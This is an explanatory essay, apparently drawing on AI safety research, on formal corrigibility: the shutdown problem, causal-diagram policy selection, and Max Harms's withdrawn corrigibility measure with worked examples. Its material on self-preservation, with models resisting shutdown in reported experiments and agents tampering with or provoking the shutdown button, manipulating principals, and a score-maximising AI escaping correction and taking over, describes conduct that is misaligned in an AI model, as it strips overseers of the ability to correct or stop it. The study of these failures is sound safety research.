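# How formal corrigibility proposals model the causal link between an AI's policy and the world

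## Corrigibility, policies and causal diagrams

An AI system is corrigible if its principal, the person or group responsible for it, can correct it, change it or shut it down, and if it does not manipulate them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that a corrigible person is someone capable of being corrected or reformed; if an employee is incorrigible, the employer can fall back on ending the contract.

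Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the term its technical meaning. They ask four things of a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

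Later papers differ in how much of the corrigibility problem they address. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) consider only a single shutdown instruction, because they think solving this case is likely key to solving the general one. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) takes a broader approach, proposing AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated principals to guide, correct and control them.

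### Why a goal-maximiser resists shutdown

Formal work usually treats an AI as an agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent takes the action with the highest average number, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An agent whose utility counts delivered parcels delivers none after someone switches it off, so staying on raises its expected utility even if survival is not one of its goals. Soares and colleagues argue that the same holds for almost any utility function. They argue that it also applies to changes of goal, because an agent nearly always scores higher on its current utility function if it keeps maximising that function.

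Adding a penalty for deception does not help much, because the agent still gains by changing what its programmers believe and so has reason to look for ways of doing it that the penalty does not define as deception. Leaving the agent uncertain about its goal does not help much either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent told to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans, whose programmers expect to correct it by voicing their dissatisfaction. The agent would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. They conclude that designers should look for a system with no incentive to resist, since a system with that incentive may find a way round the obstacles it faces.

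Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether resistance is the default, since an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and self-preservation can serve one goal while harming the rest. He also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. Clearer instructions removed much of this resistance. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5. Grok 4's rate fell only to 72%, but dropped to 2% once the instruction was stated to take priority over all others. These doubts concern how often real systems will resist and how much harm would follow. They do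 not affect the question the formal proposals start from, which is how to score an agent so that, if it does maximise its score, it gains nothing by resisting.

### The three-step shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues reduce the matter to a small game:

1. The AI acts. It may do ordinary work, but it may also disable the shutdown button or mislead the principal.
2. The principal presses the button or leaves it alone, and the AI observes which.
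3. The AI responds, by shutting down or by carrying on.

In their notation, the AI takes a first action a₁, makes an observation o and takes a second action a₂, and a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂) scores the whole sequence. The AI picks a₂ to maximise U given a₁ and o, and picks a₁ to maximise the expected value of U, anticipating its own later choice. The difficulty is that the probability of each observation, p(o ; a₁), depends on the first action, so the AI can influence whether the principal presses the button.

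A good utility function U should make the AI shut down when its shutdown button is pressed, and give it no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It should lead the AI to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, the AI should pursue its normal task.

The obvious construction rewards the AI for its normal task if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed reward c for shutting down if somebody does. This can give the AI an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose, for illustration, that the task is worth 100 and that the principal presses the button half the time if the AI doesn't interfere. The AI's expected reward is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c. Suppose also that the AI can tamper with the button, which reduces the task's value to 90 and the chance of a press to 10%. Its expected reward from tampering is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × c, which is higher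 than from not interfering if c is below 77.5. If the AI instead provokes the principal, which also reduces the task's value to 90 but raises the chance of a press to 90%, its expected reward is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × c. This is higher than from not interfering if c is above 102.5.

Soares and colleagues prove in general that for any manipulative action of either kind, some reward is low enough or high enough to make it worthwhile. The less utility the AI loses by manipulating, the narrower the safe range, and in the example both limits approach 100 as that loss falls to zero. Utility indifference is based on the idea of setting c at exactly 100, so that the AI has as much to gain with a press as without one.

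Thorstad recounts that Elliott Thornley derived a related theorem in 2024 from assumptions about an agent's preferences. These include that the preferences are transitive and that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Such an agent will reliably act to prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without the press to what it expects after it, and will press the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

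### A policy as a lookup table

A policy is a rule that specifies what an AI does in every situation it could observe. For a small problem, we can write the policy as a table. Suppose an AI runs an automated kitchen that serves either pizza or cake. It observes the diner's order slip and, through a camera, the diner's face, which we assume always shows what the diner really wants. Here are two of its possible policies.

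| Order slip | Face shows a wish for | Follow the slip | Follow the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | pizza | pizza | pizza |
| pizza | cake | pizza | cake |
| cake | pizza | cake | pizza |
| cake | cake | cake | cake |

With four possible observations and two dishes, there are sixteen such tables. A new slip only determines which row of the table applies, so an AI can respond to new evidence without changing its policy.

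In the shutdown problem, a policy consists of a first action and a response to each observation the AI might then make. Choosing a policy therefore settles both the first action and the later responses before the principal has done anything. Carey and Everitt likewise define a policy as one decision rule for each decision the AI has to make.

### Causal diagrams, observing and intervening

A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, suggests reading such a diagram as the plan for a simulator. The simulator sets each variable based on the variables with arrows into it, and many runs give the probabilities of the different values.

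The kitchen's diagram has three variables: Values (what the diner really wants), Order and Dish. Arrows run from Values to Order and from Order to Dish. Another arrow runs directly from Values to Dish, because the diner's face shows what they want whatever the slip says. This direct arrow is a side channel, which is any route other than deliberate action by which an AI can learn the principal's values.

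In each run, the simulator tosses a fair coin to decide whether the diner wants pizza or cake. The diner orders the preferred dish nine times in ten and orders the wrong one otherwise. The kitchen's policy then determines the dish. An arrow allows for an influence but does not guarantee one. Under "follow the slip", the side channel has no effect on Dish, and under "follow the face", Order has no effect on Dish.

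Suppose the kitchen follows the face. We can ask how the slip relates to the dish in two ways, and they give different answers.

Conditioning on an observation means keeping only the runs in which the slip happens to read "pizza". The diner wants pizza in 90% of these runs, so the kitchen serves it in 90% of them. Intervening means setting the variable by hand. Someone writes "pizza" on the slip in every run, whatever the diner wants, which removes the arrow from Values to Order. Half of the diners want pizza, so the kitchen serves it half the time, and it would do the same if the slip read "cake". In Judea Pearl's notation, P(Dish = pizza | Order = pizza) is 0.9, while P(Dish = pizza | do(Order = pizza)) is 0.5. The slip predicts the dish well but has no effect on it. If the kitchen's policy is "follow the slip", both probabilities are 1.

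The distinction matters when defining obedience. Carey and Everitt draw the shutdown problem as a chain in which the AI's first decision influences the human's request (H), which influences the AI's second decision. That decision influences whether the system has actually shut down (S), and S influences the human's utility. They separate the second decision from S because an AI that built other agents at the first step may decide to stop while those agents keep running. H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system has shut down.

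Their definition of obedience is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, which means that if an intervention sets the shutdown request, the AI is certain to shut down. They also define a weaker condition, which requires only that the AI never keeps running after a request that does occur. An AI that talks its user out of ever requesting shutdown trivially satisfies the weaker condition, whatever it would have done if asked. It can't satisfy the definition of obedience this way, because the intervention sets the request even when the AI has persuaded the user not to make it.

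### Choosing a policy and running it

A person or program must choose a policy before the AI can act on it. The selection model is the causal model used to score candidate policies and choose one. The deployment world is the real situation in which the AI then acts on the chosen policy. Holtman calls these the planning world and the learning world, and specifies an agent by drawing a separate diagram for each. The agent's computing core constructs the planning world, works out the best policy there and carries out that policy's actions in the learning world.

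In ordinary planning, the first diagram is meant to approximate the second. Holtman's designs make it deliberately inaccurate to obtain a safer agent. This makes sense because a model can serve as either a theory or a specification. Holtman illustrates this with a game in which the score is the sum of two dice. If a player throws two ones and records a twelve, the model is false as a theory of the game but still valid as a specification, and the player has broken the rules. Similarly, a selection model can misdescribe reality and still be a definite part of an AI's design. Designers still have to check in the deployment world whether the resulting behaviour is what anyone wanted.

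Cutting an arrow means removing a causal influence from the selection model, even though that influence may exist in the deployment world. This resembles an intervention, except that nobody actually sets the variable in the real world. In Carey and Everitt's framework, a model leaves each of the AI's decisions unspecified, and the policy specifies how they are made. The same policy may therefore lead to different events in two models that differ by one arrow.

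Three arrows are easy to confuse here, since each of them connects the AI with its surroundings.

The arrow from the world to the choice of policy represents whatever determines which policy the AI runs, such as its training, its designers' decisions or a later edit by the principal. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* models this arrow with a "policy modification function" that sets the policies of both the human and the AI. It measures corrigibility, roughly, by how far the human's policy can determine the AI's later policy.

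The arrow from the policy to the world covers everything that the table's entries bring about: dishes served, buttons disabled, principals persuaded.

The arrow from human values to the AI's action represents an influence that operates while the table stays fixed. The diner's wish shows in their face, the face determines the row of the table, and the row determines the dish. Holtman's reading of the diagrams helps distinguish this influence from a change of policy, because he treats arrows into an action as sensor signals entering the computing core and arrows out of it as commands to the machinery. Even if the side channel in the kitchen's selection model were cut, its designers could still consult diners about which table to install.

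A designer may have good reason to remove that side channel. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot policy that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user instructs, yet still shuts down when it should, because it has worked out the user's underlying values. The user gets a good result but has no control over it.

Suppose the designer scores all sixteen tables in a model without the arrow from Values to Dish, then installs the highest-scoring one in a kitchen where the camera can clearly see the diner's face. The score applies to dinners in the selection model, not to those the diner eats in the deployment world. How will a policy behave if it was chosen in a model that lacks an arrow present in reality?

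## Harms's measure of corrigibility, with the policy placed upstream of everything else

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a formal measure of corrigibility in June 2024. His selection model keeps the side channel from the principal's values to what the AI does, and he relied on the scoring formula to make that channel useless to the AI. The model omits the arrow from the world to the choice of policy.

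Harms was sure that the measure was wrong in places. He thought it would be a grave mistake to make such a formula central to training an advanced AI, and preferred to train on well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour. In 2025, Potham and Harms still listed training against a formal measure among several methods to try. Later that year, Harms withdrew his own measure.

### The diagram

For Harms, a person has power over part of the world if their values shape it through their actions. He begins with a large causal diagram of someone called Alice. Her genes influence her values, and so would brainwashing. Her values influence her deliberate actions and also her body language. Her actions influence things such as what she eats. He then compresses all this into four variables:

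- Environment (X) is everything upstream of Alice's values, including the AI. It has arrows to the other three variables.
- Values (V) is a function that gives each outcome a number. It has arrows to Actions and to Domain.
- Actions (A) is what Alice deliberately does. It has an arrow to Domain.
- Domain (D) is the part of the world over which we measure her power, such as her diet.

The arrow from Values to Domain is the side channel. The pizza-and-cake kitchen has the same structure, with Order as the action and Dish as the domain.

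Harms also assumes that no environment rules out any set of values, and that no set of values rules out any action. We can therefore always ask what Alice would have done in the same environment if she had valued something else.

### Local power

Harms first considered comparing the result of Alice's action with the result of her doing nothing. He dropped this idea because an AI could watch her body language and, as soon as she did anything at all, arrange the world to her liking. Acting would then be worth far more to her than doing nothing, but her choice of action would make no difference.

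His replacement feeds the side channel with somebody else's values. If the outcome is still good by Alice's own values, her action must have made it so. The formula for an environment x and values v is:

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

E stands for the average over many runs of the simulator. Each run goes as follows:

1. Draw a substitute set of values, v′, from a fixed distribution Q.
2. Draw Alice's action a from P(A | x, v), which describes how she acts on her real values.
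3. Draw an outcome d from P(D | x, v′, a). The world responds to her real action, but the side channel carries v′.
4. Draw another action a′ from P(A | x, v′), which describes how she would act on the substitute values.
5. Draw a baseline outcome d′ from P(D | x, v′, a′).
6. Score both outcomes by Alice's real values v, and subtract.

P stands for beliefs, ours or the AI's, about how the world works. The side channel carries v′ in both halves of the calculation, so an AI that acts on the side channel alone produces the same outcomes in both and adds nothing to Alice's power.

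### The queen's diet

Harms illustrates the formula with a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite dish 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Under Q, each dish's value is a random whole number on the same scale.

Suppose first that the servants respond only to her orders, and that they bring the right dish 70% of the time and each wrong dish 15% of the time.

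| Dish | Chance that it arrives | Value to Alice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.645 | 80 | 51.6 |
| Cake | 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.1775 | 10 | 1.775 |
| Broccoli | 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.1775 | −50 | −8.875 |

The contributions add up to 44.5. In the baseline, the orders follow random values, so each dish arrives a third of the time and the average worth to Alice is (80 + 10 − 50) / 3 = 13.33. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.33, or about 31.

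If the servants always bring what she orders, her meals are worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 70 on average. The baseline stays the same, and her local power rises to 56.67, which Harms gives as about 56.

Suppose the servants read Alice's body language and always bring her favourite dish, whatever she orders. The real Alice eats pizza at every meal. But in the formula, the servants read the substitute values v′, so each dish is equally likely whichever action she takes. Both halves equal 13.33, and her local power is 0.

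We can add to Harms's three cases a mixed one, in which the servants toss a coin before each meal to decide whether to obey the order perfectly or go by her body language.

| Servants | Average worth of Alice's real meals | Local power |
|---|---|---|
| Obey orders, right 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 |
| Obey orders, always right | 70 | 56.7 |
| Read body language, disregard orders | 80 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between orders and body language | 75 | 28.3 |

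Alice eats much worse with the clumsy servants than with the coin-tossers, but the clumsy servants score higher. Harms intends this ranking because he wants the measure to reward Alice's control over the outcome, not her satisfaction with it.

### Averaging over values, and why Q is fixed

Local power depends on one particular set of values. To get the power that an environment gives its principal whatever they value, Harms averages local power over Q:

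power(x) = E[localPower(x, v)], with v drawn from Q

In the diet example, a random person's favourite dish is worth about 50 to them, the middle one about 0 and the least liked about −50. The baseline averages 0. Perfect servants therefore give a power of roughly 0.9 × 50 − 0.05 × 50, or about 43, and clumsy servants give about 23.

Harms rejects drawing the substitute values from P(V | x), the values Alice is actually likely to have, because the AI could then raise its score by changing how likely different values are. Suppose Alice's values are certain to be the ones in the table. Then v′ always equals v, the two halves of the formula are equal, and her local power is 70 − 70 = 0 even with perfect servants. An AI could raise it to 56.67 by randomizing her tastes until every set of values was equally likely. Where acting on one's values tends to backfire, local power is negative, and the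 AI would gain by making her values more predictable.

If the designers fix Q in advance, the AI can't change Q by changing Alice's real values. Harms weights Q by simplicity, so value functions with shorter descriptions are more probable. He calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. A uniform distribution works for three dishes but not for the infinite range of things a person might value.

Harms holds the environment fixed within each calculation for a similar reason. An AI could generate a random number and use it to decide both what to aim for and which values to instil in the human. If the calculation did not hold that number fixed, supposing different values would also mean supposing a different number. The AI's aim would then always match the human's values, even though the human had achieved nothing.

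### Empowerment, similarity and corrigibility

Empowerment is the gain in power that a policy π brings compared with a null policy, π₀, under which the AI does nothing:

empowerment(π) = E[power(x ∪ π)] − E[power(x′ ∪ π₀)]

Here x is drawn from P(X∖Π | π) and x′ from P(X∖Π | π₀). X∖Π means the environment without its policy node, and x ∪ π means that environment with the policy put back. If the clumsy servants would stay clumsy when the AI did nothing, but the AI trains them to perfection under π, then empowerment is about 43 − 23 = 20.

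An AI that maximised empowerment alone would have no reason to leave the principal's values as they are. If it could increase the principal's power by reshaping those values, it would. Harms therefore adds a similarity term, sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)), which compares the values the principal is likely to have under the policy with those they would have under the null policy. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. The term uses P where power uses Q, because its purpose is to protect the values that people really have. Corrigibility is then the product:

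corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

Harms multiplies the two terms because he knows of no exchange rate between them that would justify adding them. Both have to be high for the product to be high.

One similarity function he suggests is exp(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose half of all principals would prefer pizza under the null policy, and the AI's policy raises that share to 70%. Then D = 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08, and the similarity is about 0.92. If changing people's tastes this way also raised empowerment from 20 to 23, the score would be 23 × 0.92 ≈ 21.2, compared with 20 for not interfering, so the similarity term penalizes changing people's values but doesn't forbid it.

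The measure also penalises changes that people would welcome. Harms points out that it discourages the AI from helping people develop better values, or even from discussing the history of philosophy with them. It might also lead the AI to brainwash a principal into unlearning something they had learned through the AI. He lists other gaps, including no guarantee of safe behaviour when the AI's picture of the world is flawed, no special reward for warning the principal of outcomes they failed to foresee, and no sensible behaviour from an AI that believes its principal is dead.

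### The policy as the first cause

The formula for empowerment requires a policy node that influences the environment and has no causes itself. Harms acknowledges that this means pretending the policy is "somehow upstream" of everything else.

Read literally, the model then places the AI's policy before Alice's genes. This does no harm, since the probabilities of her genes can be the same under every policy. The important feature of the model is that it has no arrows into the policy.

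P(V | π) is a conditional probability. Conditioning and intervening gave different answers for the kitchen's order slip, but they agree for the policy because no arrows point into it, meaning it isn't caused by anything else in the model. Any difference between P(V | π) and P(V | π₀) therefore counts as an effect of the AI's policy.

People's values affect which AI they choose to install. Suppose half of all principals are cautious and half are bold. Nine in ten cautious principals install an obedient AI, and the rest install one that does nothing. Among the bold, the proportions are reversed. An observer who learns that a principal has an obedient AI should conclude that the principal is cautious with 90% probability. If Harms's formula used these probabilities, the similarity term would lower the obedient policy's score because of a difference in values that the policy did not cause. Placing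 the policy upstream avoids this mistake, but the selection model then cannot represent the principal's influence over which policy the AI runs.

Harms argues that an AI whose policy comes before everything else can still learn, because evidence is part of the situation in which the policy operates. His example is a doctor whose policy is to give treatment X to anyone with symptom Y. A new patient's symptoms change what the doctor does without changing the policy.

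The symptoms do select a row of the table, as the order slip did in the kitchen. But the doctor's rule is the whole table, which came from sources such as medical school or published trials, and a hospital may replace it after enough patients come to harm. Harms's example doesn't cover these influences, and his diagram has no arrow for them.

A table can account for some changes of this kind. For example, one row might have the AI follow a new rule whenever the principal announces one. But the table can't account for engineers overwriting the software overnight, because the machine then runs a different table. This is an awkward omission in a measure of corrigibility. *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* does measure this kind of influence, as the maximum possible mutual information between the human's policy and the AI's later one, meaning how much knowing one could reveal about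 the other.

### The shutdown problem

Harms applies his measure to the three-step shutdown game. The policy node sets the AI's early action and a table that gives its late action for every combination of the principal's values and action.

The table lets the AI see all of the principal's values when it takes its late action. Harms argued that this was harmless but later found his argument mistaken. Because the principal's actual values appear in the score only through the similarity term, he had expected the best table to depend only on the principal's action and to work equally well if the AI could not see the values.

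This example, with numbers that are not from Harms, illustrates the behaviour he expected. Suppose two kinds of principal are possible and equally likely under Q. One values the AI being at work at 100 and being off at −100, and the other has the opposite values. Each presses or leaves the button in line with their values 90% of the time. If the AI follows the button, either kind of principal gets an average of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. In the baseline, the use of the button depends on values unrelated to the principal's own, so the average is 0. Power is therefore 80 − 0 = 80.

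| Early action | Late action | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | Follow the button | 80 |
| Leave the button alone | Follow the principal's values, disregard the button | 0 |
| Explain the button, so that the principal uses it correctly 99% of the time | Follow the button | 98 |
| Disable the button | Any | 0 |
| Frighten the principal into always pressing it | Any | 0 |
| Shut down at once | None | 0 |

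Under the null policy the button has no effect, so power is 0 and empowerment equals the figures in the table. An AI with a fixed reward for shutting down could gain by preventing or provoking a press, but under this measure it would lose its entire score by doing either.

In the last row, which is less obvious, Harms considers an AI that is almost certain its principal wants it to shut down. The AI still does not use its early action to shut down, because it could not then respond if the principal did something else. It waits, protects the principal's values, helps the principal to express them and prepares to carry out whatever the principal asks for. It shuts down when the principal says "shut down please".

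Harms also looked at the limiting case, in which the principal's action reveals their values completely and the AI can bring about any outcome it likes. Power is then approximately the average of:

(the highest value that v gives to any outcome) − (the value that v gives to the best outcome for v′)

The expression no longer contains the environment, so the AI gains nothing by changing the environment further. Harms was uneasy about the subtracted term, because power also increases when worlds that suit one set of values are terrible according to others.

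Harms did not claim to have solved the whole shutdown problem. The original problem calls for an AI that does useful work until somebody stops it, whereas the AI in his model spends its early action preparing for an order. A full solution needs a principal who can first set a task and later call it off, so the model has to cover more than one moment.

### Forcing the principal to order pizza

One reader objected that some orders are easier to fulfil than others. If pizza is the easiest dish to make, the AI might seem to gain by getting Alice to order pizza every time, without changing her values.

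Harms replied that her power would then be zero. In the formula, this is an environment where P(A | x, v) puts all its weight on "Pizza, please!" for every v. The actions a and a′ are then the same, so the outcomes d and d′ come from the same distribution, and their average values cancel. Power comes from the influence of values on actions, so an AI that removes this influence disempowers the principal even if it then obeys every order. The reader accepted this answer for a single round of orders.

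Partial force also lowers the score. If the AI dictates half of Alice's orders at random and leaves the rest alone, her power halves, because the dictated orders contribute nothing. Harms suspected that one could prove more generally that any pressure on the principal's action is disempowering if it comes from the AI instead of the principal's values.

That seems too strong. Suppose people always order their favourite of pizza, broccoli and cake, but the kitchen can't make cake and sends out broccoli instead. Those who prefer pizza or broccoli get something worth 50 to them on average. Those who prefer cake get broccoli, worth −25 on average, since they are as likely to rank it last as second. Power is (50 + 50 − 25) / 3 = 25. If the AI persuades people not to order cake, the cake lovers choose their second favourite, worth about 0, and power rises to about 33. Telling them truthfully that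 there is no cake would plainly be helpful, but the AI would get the same score by falsely telling them that the cake is poisoned. People's orders still depend on their values in both cases, so Harms's reply doesn't rule out the lie.

### A policy has no present moment

In the one-round model, the AI cannot influence the principal's values once the principal has begun to act. Real people's values keep changing, and an AI can influence them at any point. Harms therefore gives each time t its own Environment, Values and Actions, and keeps a single Domain for all of them, because people can care about the future and the past. He then averages over T moments:

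averageCorrigibility(π) = (1/T) × Σₜ empowermentₜ(π) × sim(P(Vₜ | π), P(Vₜ | π₀))

This gives the principal equal weight at every moment, which causes problems. If the principal orders paperclips at the start, the AI remains inclined to make them forever, however often the principal later reports a change of mind. The AI may also disobey a shutdown command, because obeying would leave the principal without an obedient assistant at all later times. It may likewise refuse to spend resources in case the principal wants them later. Evidence about what the principal will want cannot help, because power is calculated using future values drawn from Q, which does not depend on evidence.

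Harms would prefer a policy that serves the principal as they are now, but a policy specifies behaviour at all times at once and has no present. His suggestion relies on the fact that a real machine does not automatically know what time it is. An AI can behave differently on Tuesday than on Monday only if something it observes, such as a clock or a memory, differs between the two days. He therefore requires the AI to use the same lookup table for every action. The AI then uses its inputs to estimate the probability that it is at each time and that it is taking each of its two actions in the round. These probabilities replace the equal weights in the average. An AI that is sure of the time bases its behaviour only on the principal's present values and actions.

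The same reader asked whether an AI that cares only about today would alter itself so that tomorrow it still served today's principal. Harms thought the answer depended on what the principal's action communicated. An order to make paperclips would be dangerous if, under Q, it came almost only from people who valued nothing except paperclips. The AI would then have reason to make itself unresponsive to later orders.

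### The world in which the AI does nothing

The null policy also causes a problem over long periods. The similarity term compares the principal's values with those they would have if the AI did nothing. Harms points out that a principal whose AI did nothing would probably switch it off and build another. If that replacement would, on average, have changed the principal's values, the real AI scores higher by making the same changes, so it ends up brainwashing its principal.

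Other people's influence has the same effect. Another reader noted that the AI could not protect its principal from outside manipulation, because protection would give the principal different values from those they would have in the null-policy world. Harms agreed, and thought the AI could not even let the principal use a general tool, such as a fortress, for protection. In the extreme, the AI might manipulate the principal on behalf of whoever would otherwise have done so.

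His proposed repair shortens the period in which the AI does nothing. Each minute, the AI consults a quantum coin that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of making it freeze for that minute. Otherwise, it acts normally. P(V | π₀) can then mean the values the principal would have if the coin froze the AI for this one minute. A minute's inaction would hardly change anyone's values, so the comparison in effect uses the principal's current values. An AI scored this way could build the fortress on request, even if living there for years would give the principal quite different values from those they would have had outside.

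## Why the measure failed, and the attempt to remove the arrow from human values

Harms withdrew his measure in late 2025, about a year and a half after proposing it. He had found that an AI with the highest possible score would escape correction, take over the Earth and ruin it, and that it might torture people and try to do the same to aliens. He noticed the error while working through a toy problem at a reader's request. Other researchers who read his work all seem to have missed it, though few had checked the mathematics closely. Harms added warnings to the original and recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale.

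The measure failed because of how the formula uses the side channel from the principal's values to the AI. An AI that sees both the values and the action can check whether they agree, and it scores best by behaving very differently when they do. Harms had expected the AI to have no use for the values.

### The AI as a function of two inputs

Harms simplifies the problem with two assumptions. The principal's action fully reveals the values behind it, and the AI can bring about any outcome it chooses. We can then treat the AI as a function f(s, r), where s is the set of values it sees through the side channel, r is the set of values the action reveals, and the result is an outcome. The formula for power becomes:

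power = E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))], with v and v′ drawn independently from Q

In both halves, the AI sees v′ and the outcome is evaluated using the values v. The action reveals v in the first half and v′ in the subtracted half.

Harms had reasoned that the AI should serve the values revealed by the action, since the outcome in the first half is evaluated by those values. In the subtracted half, the AI has no access to v, so it could do little to make the outcome bad by v's standards specifically. If it tried to do so by departing from the revealed values, it would risk lowering the first half as well.

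To see what is wrong with this, suppose Q contains N equally likely value functions, v₁ to v_N. The AI's lookup table then has N² rows, one for each pair of seen and revealed values, and we can work out the best outcome for each row separately.

A row in which the seen values vⱼ differ from the revealed values vᵢ comes up only in the first half, where vᵢ is also used to judge the outcome. The AI does best by choosing whatever ranks highest under vᵢ, so it obeys.

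Now take a row in which both are vⱼ. It comes up in the first half when the two draws happen to coincide, and adds vⱼ(d) for the chosen outcome d. It also comes up in the subtracted half every time v′ is vⱼ, whichever of the N value functions is the judge, and this subtracts v₁(d) + v₂(d) + … + v_N(d). The two vⱼ(d) terms cancel:

contribution of a matched row = −(1/N²) × Σ vᵢ(d), summed over every i except j

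The AI therefore does best in this row by choosing the outcome with the lowest total value according to all the other value functions, so the principal's own values don't affect its choice. Harms reaches the same conclusion by noting that when v equals v′, the two halves are equal whatever the AI does, so it loses nothing by ruining the outcome in that case.

In deployment, the values the AI sees and the action it observes come from the same person, so they normally match. This resembles the subtracted half of the formula. The rows in which the AI obeys come up mostly in the calculation, when it pairs one person's order with another person's values.

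The AI can aim for outcomes that most value functions under Q would rate very low, though it can't aim specifically at what its principal would hate. Harms expects it to seek out whatever a being with typical values would recoil from. An easy way to do this is to alter itself so that nobody can correct it and then turn as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

### Three diners and a burnt dish

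A numerical example, not from Harms, illustrates the effect. In a small kitchen, three diners are equally likely under Q, and the menu includes a burnt dish that all of them hate.

| Diner | Pizza | Cake | Broccoli | Burnt dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 4 | 0 | −10 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 | −10 |
| Cleo | 4 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

Suppose the kitchen always serves the favourite dish of whichever diner placed the order. In the first half of the formula, the judge always gets their own favourite, worth 10. In the subtracted half, the judge gets the favourite of a randomly chosen diner, worth (10 + 4 + 0) / 3 ≈ 4.7 on average. The score is 10 − 4.7, or about 5.3.

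Suppose instead that the kitchen serves the burnt dish whenever the order and the face match, and obeys the order otherwise. In the first half, the order and the face differ in six of the nine combinations and match in three, so the average is (6 × 10 − 3 × 10) / 9 ≈ 3.3. In the subtracted half they always match, so the kitchen always serves the burnt dish, worth −10. The score is 3.3 − (−10), or about 13.3.

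This second policy has the highest score. When Ana orders pizza with Ana's face, pizza contributes −(0 + 4) = −4 in the units of the table, cake −10 and broccoli −14, while the burnt dish contributes +20, so every real diner who orders a favourite gets the burnt dish.

Ordering mistakes do not rescue the measure. If actions reveal values only imperfectly, we can rearrange Harms's full formula so that the row with seen values s and action a contributes an amount proportional to:

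Σ Q(v) × [P(a | v) − P(a | s)] × v(d), summed over every v

The bracket is positive for people who are more likely than s to take this action, negative for people who are less likely, and zero for s. Suppose each diner orders their favourite 90% of the time and each of the other two edible dishes 5% of the time. When Ana orders pizza, the bracket is 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85 for both Ben and Cleo, so the kitchen still does best by serving what they hate. When Ana orders cake by mistake, the bracket is 0.85 for Ben and zero for the others, so the kitchen serves Ben's favourite, which is cake. Diners therefore get an edible meal only when they order a dish other than their favourite, and the average real dinner is worth −8.8.

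### Why earlier examples did not reveal the error

If we remove the burnt dish from the options, the best choice when Ana orders pizza is pizza, since −4 is higher than −10 or −14. The AI now looks perfectly obedient, though it is the same AI that ruined every dinner before.

The queen's diet example had this limitation. Under Q, each dish's value was a random number centred on 0, so every dish was worth the same on average and the subtracted half was 0 whatever the servants did. The shutdown example with two kinds of principal had the same limitation, because whatever one valued at 100 the other valued at −100. The error appears only when an outcome is bad according to most values at once. If the kitchen also had a dish that everybody rated at −100, servants who maximised the score would bring it to anyone who ordered their true favourite.

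An AI could therefore obey every order in a restricted test and still have a policy that would turn ruinous once the AI could bring about something that almost everyone hates. Harms raised a more general worry about testing when he withdrew the measure. An engineer who has stopped an engine from making a worrying noise can run the engine to check whether the fault has gone too, but the equivalent trial of a highly capable AI might be impossible to reverse. Harms concluded that testing can help if engineers have a good theory of what to look for, and that nobody has one yet. In the kitchen example, a tester who knew the formula for a matched row would know to put a burnt dish on the menu.

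Harms also became less confident that an almost corrigible AI would be easy to correct, after Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at his institute, persuaded him that a small change to a mind need not produce a small change in its corrigibility. *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded discussion between the two, introduces Gillen as sceptical that aiming for corrigibility alone would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt. Harms still considers corrigibility the most promising target. One commenter suggested that researchers publish broken proposals like his as exercises in which readers look for the flaw, because practice at finding such errors is rare.

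### Dropping the subtracted half

Harms considered two repairs. The obvious one keeps only the first half of the formula:

power′ = E[v(d)], with a drawn from P(A | x, v) and d from P(D | x, v′, a)

The matched rows no longer create a perverse incentive, because each row is now scored only according to the person who gave the order. In the kitchen, serving that person's favourite scores 10, while serving the burnt dish in matched cases scores 3.3. The AI can still see a face, but the face belongs to v′, which the simulator draws independently of v, so it carries no information about who will judge the dinner. The AI therefore does best by following the order, whichever face it sees.

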